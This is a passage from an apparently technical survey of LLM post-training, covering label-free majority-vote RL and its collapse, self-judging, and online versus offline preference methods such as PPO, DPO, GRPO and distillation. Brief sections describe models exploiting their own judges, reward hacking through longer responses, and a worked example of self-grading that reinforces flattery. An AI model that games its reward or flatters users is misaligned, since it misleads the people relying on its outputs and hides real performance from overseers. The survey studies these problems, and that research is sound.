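Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation for this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines the updates from a whole batch, so at practical batch sizes a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. Correct votes push the parameters in a shared direction, while wrong votes on different questions push in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. In the first batch of one run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

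On this account, the effect of label errors depends on whether they resemble one another. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random did not change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses ruined it. The match between voting and correct labels holds only for individual training steps, and the model trained on correct labels still performed better in the end.

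Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses a simplified mathematical model to explain why large training sets are more dangerous. Some parameters affect every answer in the same way, for example by favouring a particular number. Voting on each problem reinforces this shared bias, while a preference for a particular answer to one problem is reinforced only by that problem's share of the training. With more problems, individual answers take longer to settle, which gives the shared bias more time to take over. A model that starts out confident in its separate answers is safer because the shared bias is less able to change them.

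Ding tested this on a small Transformer, the type of network language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. The theory's predictions could be used to rank runs by risk, but they underestimated how often runs collapsed.

### Delaying collapse

The starting model matters more than most training settings. In He and colleagues' runs, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, while the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, built from the same model, improved for a while before collapsing. The step at which a model collapses predicts how much it would gain from RL with correct answers, so a short run without labels can help developers choose a model to train.

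Stopping training early preserves the gains, but it requires knowing when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small validation set with correct answers to decide, which brings back a little outside feedback.

Other methods make the vote harder for the model to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also asks the model a rephrased version of each question and bases the reward on agreement across the two versions. The accuracy of its votes stayed stable on three Qwen models where plain voting collapsed. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the reward when a vote looks unreliable. In one comparison, this raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 57.6% to 59.7%.

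A model can also learn to check answers as it learns to produce them. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses majority votes to train the model as a verifier, then uses the verifier to remove answers that are popular but wrong. The model's accuracy at checking its own work rose from about 55% to over 85%, and CoVerRL beat other label-free methods by 4.7 to 5.9% on mathematics.

Self-judging works especially well on tasks where answers are easy to check. In a study by He et al., models judged their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The reward's accuracy dipped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judging, then recovered while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just above 60% to over 80%.

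### The strongest positive results

The best results come from methods that use more of each response than its vote for a final answer. One such method is CANON, from *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026). It uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and gives it one of the solutions that reached the majority answer. At each step of the model's other attempts, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the model learns to match those probabilities without being given the solution. The model therefore learns from every step of an attempt, even when the attempt ends in a minority answer.

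On 83 competition problems, CANON raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 66.0% to 76.5%, while majority-vote RL reached 70.3%. GRPO with correct answers eventually reached 79.6% on those problems, but on a different competition it scored 39.7%, almost the same as CANON's 39.5%.

Gkountouras and colleagues argue that this is more than sharpening. On AIME 2025, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 46.7% to 63.3%. But the test has only 30 problems, and 32 failures do not show that a model had no chance of solving a problem, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would fail every time in 72% of cases. The result does show that training can make very rare successes common.

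The gains depended largely on the original vote. Across 1,493 cases, accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was right but held less than half the votes. It fell by 3.0 points where a wrong answer held at least half, which happened in only 41 cases. In preliminary tests, a second round helped slightly, but further rounds made results worse.

*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids voting on hard problems. For 28% of the training problems on which Qwen3-4B was unsure, no answer was shared by half of its attempts. On the rest, the most common answer was wrong 31% of the time. The paper's method, STONE, has the model write up to three easier related problems and keep at most two that it answers consistently. A frozen teacher then scores the model's attempts at the hard problem, with the worked solutions to the easier ones as context.

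| Average over five mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no long reasoning | 41.0% | 43.6% |
| Teacher sees the correct solution | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| STONE | 54.2% | 66.3% |
| Original model, with long reasoning | 74.9% | 76.1% |

STONE beat the method that used correct solutions by a wide margin. When Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same training settings and problems, STONE still led by 9.3 and 13.0 points. They suggest that a full solution limits the teacher to one approach, while easier examples help it assess whatever approach the model takes.

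As the last row of the table shows, the original models already scored higher when they could reason at length before answering. STONE may therefore mostly have taught them to use existing ability in shorter answers. With long reasoning, STONE added only 2.7 and 3.1 points. On another model, Gemma 4 E4B, it only matched training with correct solutions. Chen and colleagues also reported the best saved version of the model for each benchmark, and picking that version requires correct answers.

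### Judges that favour their own work

Open-ended responses have no final answer to vote on, so the model has to grade them. It can favour its own outputs over those of other models, a bias called self-preference. In comparisons on Arena-Hard, *UDA* (2025) found that some models underrated their own answers by as much as 38% relative to other judges, while others overrated theirs by up to 90%. More capable models often show a stronger bias.

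A model may score its own responses highly because it is biased or because they are better. To distinguish the two, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's scores for its own responses with trusted "gold" judgements of the same responses. It identifies writing style and the judge's post-training data as two influences on the bias.

In a self-rewarding loop, the model wrote all the responses it grades, so a bonus it gives equally to all of them cancels out when they are compared. Its bias does harm when it favors some responses over others, such as those closest to its usual style or those containing an error it habitually makes. Inflated grades, which were a problem in meta-rewarding, can appear even without such training. When Song and colleagues had models score their own mathematics answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

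### Why agreement says little about values

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can check afterwards whether the model's most common answer was right. They have no equivalent check for values. Consistent answers cannot show that a model has the values people intend it to have, because a model that flatters users in every sample is also consistent.

Filtering can also make a model worse if the model favors the wrong responses. Suppose 60% of its responses are honest and the rest are flattering, and it keeps 50% of the honest ones and 90% of the flattering ones. The honest share falls to 45% after one round and 32% after two, while the model's grades for its own work go up.

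Larger batches would not correct an unintended value either. The cancellation that Wilson and colleagues found depends on errors being specific to individual questions, and they expect self-generated labels to fail where errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions. An unintended value is a shared error because it pushes responses to many prompts in the same direction.

A written specification like SIGMA's supplies the intended values from outside, but the model still trains on its own interpretation of the document. Checking that interpretation requires human judgement or tests that do not rely on the model's own grades.

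## Which methods belong to more than one family?

Constitutional AI and SPIN fit the self-improvement family only loosely, and other well-known methods are also hard to assign to one family, partly because many papers treat "online" and "on-policy" as the same thing. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them. Training is online if new data arrives during training and offline if the dataset stays fixed. It is on-policy if the model learns from its own current responses and off-policy if it learns from any others.

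### Four combinations

| | On-policy responses | Off-policy responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Online** | GRPO with one update per batch | Asynchronous RL, which learns from responses by a slightly older copy of the policy |
| **Offline** | DPO on pairs that the starting policy wrote, at the first update only | DPO on pairs that other models wrote |

If the starting policy generated the pairs in an offline dataset, they are on-policy only until the first update changes the policy. Scoring them again later does not make them on-policy, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, because it updates only the judgements and the responses still come from the old policy.

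Some losses can be used both online and offline, so the loss alone does not determine a method's family. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained models both ways with the IPO loss. The offline version took both responses in each pair from a dataset, while the online version sampled both from the current policy. DPO is likewise offline in its usual form but can be run online. PPO is less flexible because it is designed for responses sampled from the policy. Tang and colleagues left it out because they saw no clear way to run it offline.

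### A scale from online to offline

Online and offline training are two ends of a scale. One copy of the model generates responses while another learns from them, and Lanchantin and colleagues define $s$ as the number of updates the learning copy makes before the generating copy is updated to match it. At $s = 1$, every update uses responses from the latest model, so training is online. At $s = \infty$, the generating copy is never updated, so all the responses come from the starting model and training is offline. Values in between give semi-online training, and they tested 5, 10 and 100.

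At $s = 10$, the first update after each refresh is on-policy, and the tenth uses responses from a model that is nine updates old. Lanchantin and colleagues used semi-online training only with DPO. They kept GRPO at $s = 1$ because the proof that justifies reusing older responses in PPO assumes a separate advantage for each token, and GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response.

Iterative DPO is closer to the offline end. The model answers a set of prompts, a judge turns the answers into pairs, and DPO trains on all of them before the new model answers the next set. If a round has 6,400 pairs and each update uses 64, a single pass takes 100 updates, so $s = 100$. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied $s$ from 1 to 64 in runs of 256 updates. At 64, the policy generated new responses only four times per run. The paper compares such settings to the rounds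 of training Meta used for Llama 3.1.

Asynchronous RL produces old responses for a different reason. In ordinary online training, generation and learning take turns, so some processors may sit idle. An asynchronous system runs both at once on separate processors, which Lambert calls actors and learners. In the simplest version, the learner trains on one batch while the actors write the next, so the policy always learns from responses by its previous version. Larger systems may mix responses from several versions in one batch. *DORA* (2026), which describes one such system, gives the usual limit as

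$$v(\theta) - v(w_i) \le K$$

where $v(\theta)$ is the version number of the policy in training and $v(w_i)$ is that of the copy that wrote response $i$. With $K = 0$, all the data is on-policy.

$K$ limits the age of a response, whereas $s$ sets how often the generating copy gets new parameters. With no other delay, the oldest response is $s - 1$ updates old. An asynchronous system can send new parameters after every update and still train on older responses, because the learner may make several updates while an actor finishes a long one. When near-on-policy data is needed, the system in *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) sends new parameters every one to four updates, but this does not guarantee that every response is current. The system can also mix stored responses with new ones, so a single run can combine online and offline data.

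The practical limit depends on the algorithm. Many algorithms correct for a response's age by weighting it with a probability ratio like PPO's, and small changes multiply over a long response. If each of 200 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the whole response becomes about 52 times as likely. A few responses can then dominate an update. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the learning rate when this happens, chooses a baseline that reduces the noise, and reports stable training on data up to 128 steps old. No value of $s$ or $K$ marks a natural boundary between the families, but methods with a finite $s$ still count as online if an outside signal scores the new responses.

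### Rejection sampling and STaR

Rejection sampling generates several responses to each prompt, keeps the good ones and uses them for SFT. For mathematics, a verifier keeps the responses with correct answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call the method offline when the SFT model generates all the responses before training. If the current policy generates them instead, the method is online. In both versions, the update gives a correct response a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of 0, so only the source of the responses differs. If the model itself chose which responses to keep, rejection sampling would be a self-improvement method.

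STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) repeats a similar process in rounds. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters, and showed it about ten examples of worked reasoning. The model then wrote reasoning and an answer for each question in a dataset, and they fine-tuned it on the responses whose answers matched the recorded ones. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint from the training example. On a test of common sense, the fine-tuned GPT-J scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

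STaR belongs with the online methods, although Zelikman and colleagues describe it as a way for a model to improve itself. The model writes its own reasoning but learns only from reasoning that leads to the recorded answer. They show that STaR approximates a policy-gradient method with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

STaR does not fit the $s$ scale exactly, however. The first round lasts 40 updates and each later round is 20% longer, but every round restarts from the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting. From the second round on, the model that wrote the responses has therefore had more training than the model that begins learning from them, whereas in semi-online training the generating copy is always an earlier version of the model being trained.

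### When the judge is a copy of the policy

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) performs when the model judging the responses is closer in size to the policy. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to those of the SFT model 71% of the time when the judge was a much larger PaLM 2, and 68% of the time when the judge was the same size as the policy. Lee and colleagues do not call the same-size setup strict self-improvement, because the policy had gone through SFT on summaries and the judge had not.

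For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used one model as both the judge and the starting policy. The judge assigned a probability to each rating from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted average. If the judge split its probability equally between 7 and 8, for example, the reward would be 7.5 before rescaling. People preferred the trained policy's responses 66% of the time, which Lee and colleagues count as strict self-improvement.

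The judge stayed frozen, though, so the two models differed after the first update. A frozen reward model counts as an outside signal even if it started as a copy of the policy, but it is first trained on preference data. This judge had only a grading prompt and what the starting policy had already learned, so self-improvement is the better label. Unlike the judge in a self-rewarding loop, it cannot improve as the policy does.

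### Pairs with a built-in winner

SPIN, the self-play method of Chen and colleagues, always treats demonstrations as preferable to the model's own responses. In *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a toolkit for this kind of training, one copy of the model both generates these responses and serves as the reference model. The newly trained model replaces that copy after each round.

SPIN's chosen responses are offline data, while its rejected ones are semi-online. The preference comes from outside the model, but it is fixed before training and does not depend on what the model writes. SPIN therefore falls between the offline and online families. It resembles self-improvement only because the model trains against its earlier versions.

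### A teacher that scores every token

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which is often larger. In the usual form, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, so the data is off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher evaluates it token by token. A common version gives each token the score

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

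where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Suppose a student summarising the supplier's email starts to invent a reason for the delay with a token to which it gave a probability of 0.4. If the teacher gives that token 0.05, the score is $\log(0.05/0.4)$, or about −2.1, and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is about +0.7.

On-policy distillation resembles a policy-gradient update with a separate reward for each token. It meets both conditions for an online method because the student writes new responses and an outside model scores them. A negative score alone does not identify a better token. Unlike the reward in RLHF, however, the teacher's signal can also include its probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which show the student what to write instead. Song and Zheng exclude SPIN from on-policy distillation because SPIN has no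 such teacher and compares only whole responses.

The teacher need not be larger than the student. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which both models were FLAN-T5 Large, but only the teacher had gone through SFT on school mathematics. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems and the student 14.4%. After distillation, the student surpassed the teacher, and distillation on the student's own responses worked best.

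The teacher can even be the same model as the student, given more information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher sees the problem and a reference solution, while the student sees only the problem. Both assign probabilities to each token of the student's attempt, and the student learns to match the teacher's. The method has no separate judge, but it still uses outside information in the form of the reference solution. CANON, the label-free method that also uses a copy of the model as the teacher, replaces the reference solution with one that reached the model's own majority answer. CANON is therefore a self-improvement method, because it needs no outside information.

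### Why published classifications disagree

*A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi et al., 2024) puts online/offline and on-policy/off-policy in separate columns. It lists self-rewarding models as online and off-policy, and InstructGPT and RLOO as offline and on-policy. The survey counts preference training as online only if people label new data or the model judges its own responses. InstructGPT is therefore offline, even though PPO generates responses throughout training, because its reward model learned from existing human comparisons and people made no new ones during RL.

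The survey's entries for Constitutional AI, listed as on-policy, and the RLAIF of Lee and colleagues, listed as off-policy, are harder to defend, because both methods use RL on the policy's own responses. In a later version, Wang and colleagues group RLHF, AI feedback and iterative DPO as on-policy methods and most forms of DPO as offline ones. This grouping makes "on-policy" the opposite of "offline" and so merges distinctions that the earlier version separated.

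Hugging Face divides the trainers in its TRL library into online methods, offline methods, reward modelling and knowledge distillation. Self-improvement has no heading, perhaps because the headings classify pieces of software. A self-rewarding loop can use the ordinary DPO trainer, which works the same way whether a person or a model judged the pairs. The trainer for on-policy distillation appears under distillation, even though the student generates responses during training, as in online methods.

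Zhao and colleagues sort methods by where the responses come from, so distillation is off-policy when the teacher wrote the text and on-policy when the student did. They class both self-improvement loops and RLHF as on-policy learning, and place online DPO between standard DPO and RL. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, groups iterative DPO, SPIN and GRPO as online methods with "structured self-improvement". Song uses the phrase for training on the model's own outputs, even when a verifier judges them, and discusses self-rewarding models separately, when considering who supplies the judgements.

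### Twelve methods by three properties

Most of these disagreements disappear if the table has separate columns for where the responses come from, where the judgements come from and how often new responses are generated. The entries below describe each method's usual form.

| Method | Who writes the responses | What judges them | When new responses arrive | Closest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Other models or people | Recorded preferences | Never | Offline |
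| Rejection sampling, one round | Starting policy | Verifier or reward model | Never | Offline |
| SPIN | People and the last round's policy | The demonstration always wins | Each round | Offline or online |
| Iterative DPO | Last round's policy | People or a reward model | Each round | Online |
| STaR | Last round's policy | Recorded answers | Each round | Online |
| Semi-online DPO | Recent copy of the policy | Verifier or reward model | Every $s$ updates | Online |
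| Asynchronous RL | Copies up to $K$ updates old | Verifier or reward model | Continuously | Online |
| GRPO | Current policy | Verifier or reward model | Each batch | Online |
| On-policy distillation | Current policy | Teacher's probabilities | Each batch | Online |
| RLAIF with the starting policy as judge | Current policy | Frozen copy of the starting policy | Each batch | Self-improvement |
| Self-rewarding | Last round's policy | The same policy | Each round | Self-improvement |
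| TTRL | Current policy | Majority vote of its own answers | Each batch | Self-improvement |

The family labels don't show how old the responses are, so iterative DPO with a few long rounds gets the same label as GRPO with new responses for every update. They also don't show how detailed the training signal is, which ranges from one bit per response in STaR to a score for every token in distillation. They do distinguish methods by the kind of mistake that training can correct, as the email example illustrated.

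## How much better do online methods perform?

Online methods beat offline ones in most direct comparisons, but the margin ranges from less than one point to more than 40. The margin depends on what the test measures, where the offline responses came from and how carefully the researchers tuned each method. Offline training sometimes wins, usually because the starting model's own responses were poor or because the researchers cut down the online run to save computation.

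### PPO against DPO in 2024

In early 2024, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on about 170,000 human comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model won 42% of the time, the DPO model won 30%, and the rest were ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28%.

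In the safety test, DPO's result depended heavily on its data. Starting from the same model, PPO produced safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. DPO rose to 95.8% after extra SFT on safe responses and after pairs with matching safety labels were removed. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but its responses were less helpful than PPO's. It scored −2.96 for helpfulness and PPO scored +1.69, on a scale where zero is the level of an earlier safety-trained model.

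PPO also led clearly in competitive programming, where test cases supplied the reward. These are the results for Code Llama 34B:

| Problems solved | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

The DPO model that solved no problems had trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and it ended up writing meaningless fragments of code. The result is therefore as much a reason for caution about training on responses the model didn't generate as about offline training. Iterative DPO used the policy's own programs on APPS, but when none of its five attempts at a problem was correct, it used the dataset's solution as the chosen response.

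PPO also needed a lot of tuning. A basic version with batches of 64 solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the SFT model's score. Reaching the 44.4% in the table required normalised advantages, much larger batches and a reference model that was gradually updated towards the policy.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B and gave both methods the same labelled pairs, drawn from five datasets in turn. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher. Breaking the difference down by skill and dataset shows how uneven it was:

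| Skill | Average difference, PPO minus DPO | Range across the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| Factuality | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |

Coding is the only skill in which PPO did better on every dataset. The safety figure comes almost entirely from one dataset, which consists of votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Most of the loss in truthfulness also comes from a single dataset. PPO was ahead in truthfulness on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets.

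The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A team with poor preference data would therefore gain more by replacing the data than by switching to PPO. With PPO, a team can also improve results by using a better reward model. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on school mathematics from 53.0% to 58.0%, but raised the overall average by only 0.6 points.

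### The same loss from offline to online

Switching from DPO to PPO changes both the loss and the source of the responses, so these comparisons cannot show how much fresh responses contribute. Lanchantin and colleagues isolated this effect by running DPO at several points between offline and online. They varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the responses. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the responses in all the offline pairs, so no run learned from another model's text.

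For mathematics, they trained on competition-style problems with a verifier:

| Accuracy | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

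Offline DPO improved Math500 scores a little over half as much as online DPO did. The semi-online and online runs all finished within two points of one another, too close to rank given standard errors of more than one point. Refreshing the responses every 100 updates therefore worked as well as refreshing them after every update. The AMC23 results add little evidence because their standard errors are between four and seven points.

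The comparison is not perfectly clean. In the mathematics runs, the online and semi-online versions of DPO also refreshed the reference model, which the offline version kept fixed. For open-ended requests, all the DPO runs kept it fixed, and the gap was much larger. These runs used a reward model and 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the trained models:

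| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

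(The paper swaps the headings of the two middle columns. The order here agrees with its later results.)

Online DPO scored 12 to 30 points higher than offline DPO on every measure. The size of the lead depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, the semi-online model with $s = 10$ was 21 points ahead of the offline one with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but less than five points ahead with GPT-4o. Online DPO beat GRPO on three of the four measures and lost on the fourth. Training with $s = 100$ was unstable here, perhaps because a full pass through the 1,000 prompts took only about 32 updates.

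Some of the improvement on open-ended tasks may be reward hacking. The reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and the online and semi-online models wrote longer ones as training went on. To compensate, Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to select among saved versions of each model, and AlpacaEval also corrects its win rates for length. In mathematics, by contrast, short answers were more often correct early in training, and online DPO with a fixed reference model could collapse into very short responses that earned less reward.

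Online training also made the model's output less varied. The entropy of its next-token predictions fell sharply in all the online and semi-online mathematics runs, and fell less on open-ended requests. The offline mathematics run showed no such fall, but the researchers measured entropy on the training responses, which in that run came from the unchanged starting model. Offline DPO may therefore have reduced variety too. Adding a reward for high entropy did not reliably solve the problem.

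A model can improve greatly on one kind of task while getting worse on another. After online DPO on the ChatGPT prompts alone, the model's Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on the math and ChatGPT prompts together, each with its own reward, raised it to 57.3%. That model also scored 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge, slightly higher than the model trained only on the ChatGPT prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test how much offline DPO on the ChatGPT prompts would have lowered math accuracy.

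### When the model's own responses are too weak

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was a favourable starting point because Meta had already trained it to follow instructions and its own responses were good enough to learn from. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM* that a weaker model can do better when trained on other models' responses than on its own. They ran two rounds of DPO on three models. In each round, a model trained either on the responses in UltraFeedback or on responses it had just written to the same prompts. The same preference model labelled both sets of pairs.

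| Responses used in each round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Llama 3 always gained more from training on its own responses than on the dataset. Phi-2 always did better with the dataset, and training on its own responses in the first round made it worse. Zephyr, which had been through SFT but no preference training, did best when trained on the dataset first and then on its own responses. Reversing that order lowered its win rate by 11 points.

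Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. At first, a model rarely writes responses that the judge would rate highly, so it needs varied examples from elsewhere. Later, it can write good responses itself, and the quality of the pairs matters more than their variety. A further test on Zephyr supports this. Responses from Llama 3, which were better than the dataset's but less varied, added 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 12.7 for the dataset. In a second round, after training on the dataset, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the dataset and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses.

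The paper also offers a way to choose a source before training. The preference model compares the policy's responses with the dataset's, and the policy then trains on whichever source wins more often. Llama 3's own responses won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of training on the dataset, Zephyr's win rate rose to 66%. The rule picked the better source in eight of the nine cases in the table.

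The rule is less dependable with other losses. After a first round of training on the dataset with a loss called SLiC-HF, the rule was to use Llama 3's own responses for the second round, but doing so reduced the win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### A short online phase before offline training

A brief period of online training may also improve an offline dataset. In *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, Verma and Ravindran (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for a limited number of steps, then sampled eight responses from the resulting policy for each of 1,500 mathematics problems. For each problem with both correct and incorrect responses, they paired one of each, which gave about 700 pairs. They then used DPO to train a fresh copy of the original model on these pairs, so the online phase affected the final model only through the data.

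| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | – |
| Offline DPO | 56.2% | 2.2 |
| 150 steps of GRPO, then offline DPO | 62.4% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 steps of GRPO, then offline DPO | 57.6% | 20.8 |
| 1,000 steps of GRPO, groups of 2 | 51.6% | 26.6 |
| 1,000 steps of GRPO, groups of 4 | 53.2% | 52.2 |

The combination beat GRPO by 10.8 points with about a seventh of the computation (about a quarter, according to the paper's abstract). However, this is weak evidence of how GRPO performs at its best, because Verma and Ravindran limited its responses to 384 tokens to save time. The limit cut off some solutions before the answer, so correct reasoning was marked wrong. The responses used for DPO could run to 512 tokens.

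Verma and Ravindran's groups were also very small, with only two answers each. When the reward is simply right or wrong, both answers in a group of two get the same reward at least half the time, and GRPO learns nothing from them. Lanchantin and colleagues used groups of eight, and their GRPO model beat offline DPO by more than four points on a similar test. In Verma and Ravindran's experiment, even plain offline DPO beat GRPO, which suggests that the setup put the online run at a disadvantage.

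The more informative comparison is between the two offline runs, at 62.4% and 56.2%. They used the same loss and starting model and almost the same number of pairs, and differed only in the policy that generated the responses. The benefit was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy rose from 47.1% with plain offline DPO to 49.4% after a 500-step online phase, and a 150-step phase did not help. Llama often gave answers in a format that the verifier could not parse, and Verma and Ravindran think it needed longer to learn the right one.

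They attribute the improvement to more informative pairs. A moderately trained policy has more questions that it answers correctly in about half its attempts, while a heavily trained one has less uncertainty to exploit. The evidence is thin. Across the six online phase lengths they tested, the share of these evenly balanced questions had a correlation of only 0.37 with final accuracy.

### Two more cases for offline training

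In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used DPO to improve EuroLLM-9B in several European languages. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model scored them. DPO then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring response over one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. In a side experiment on Danish, this offline method raised the average benchmark score by about 0.6 points after 200 steps, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more.

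Zhang and colleagues argue that online training creates a feedback loop in which the policy keeps adapting to the reward model's biases, whereas the reward model scores a fixed dataset only once. This over-optimisation could explain the result, but the online run also had only 16 responses per prompt to choose from. The test covered only one language and one online method, and Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive. The benchmarks mostly measured skills such as reading comprehension and knowledge, which preference training changes little, so even the best method gained less than a point on a starting score of 65.

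In the same paper, the policy did improve more when trained on its own responses than on another model's. When EuroLLM-9B trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, it gained at most 1.7 points on any language and often nothing. With its own responses, it gained up to 3.6. The smaller model probably also wrote worse responses, which may explain part of the difference.

Online training is especially slow and expensive for research agents, which answer a question by searching the web over many steps. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *OffSeeker* that 50 training steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees alone, and that each took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained Qwen3-8B entirely offline, using SFT on 33,000 recorded searches and then DPO on 21,000 pairs. The pairs came from the SFT model's own attempts, which a stronger language model scored.

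DPO improved the SFT model on all six benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The resulting agent beat WebExplorer-8B, which was trained with online RL, on three of them and lost on the other three. On a Chinese web-browsing test it scored 26.6, while an online-trained agent with 32 billion parameters scored 25.5. These systems learned from different data, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of online training.

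Zhou and colleagues also list scores for two other agents before and after online RL, which is closer to a controlled comparison. On the same Chinese test, WebSailor-V2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, improved from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1. Evidently an agent can be strong without online RL, but WebSailor-V2 gained far more from it than OffSeeker gained from DPO.

### Small models, model judges and a missing comparison

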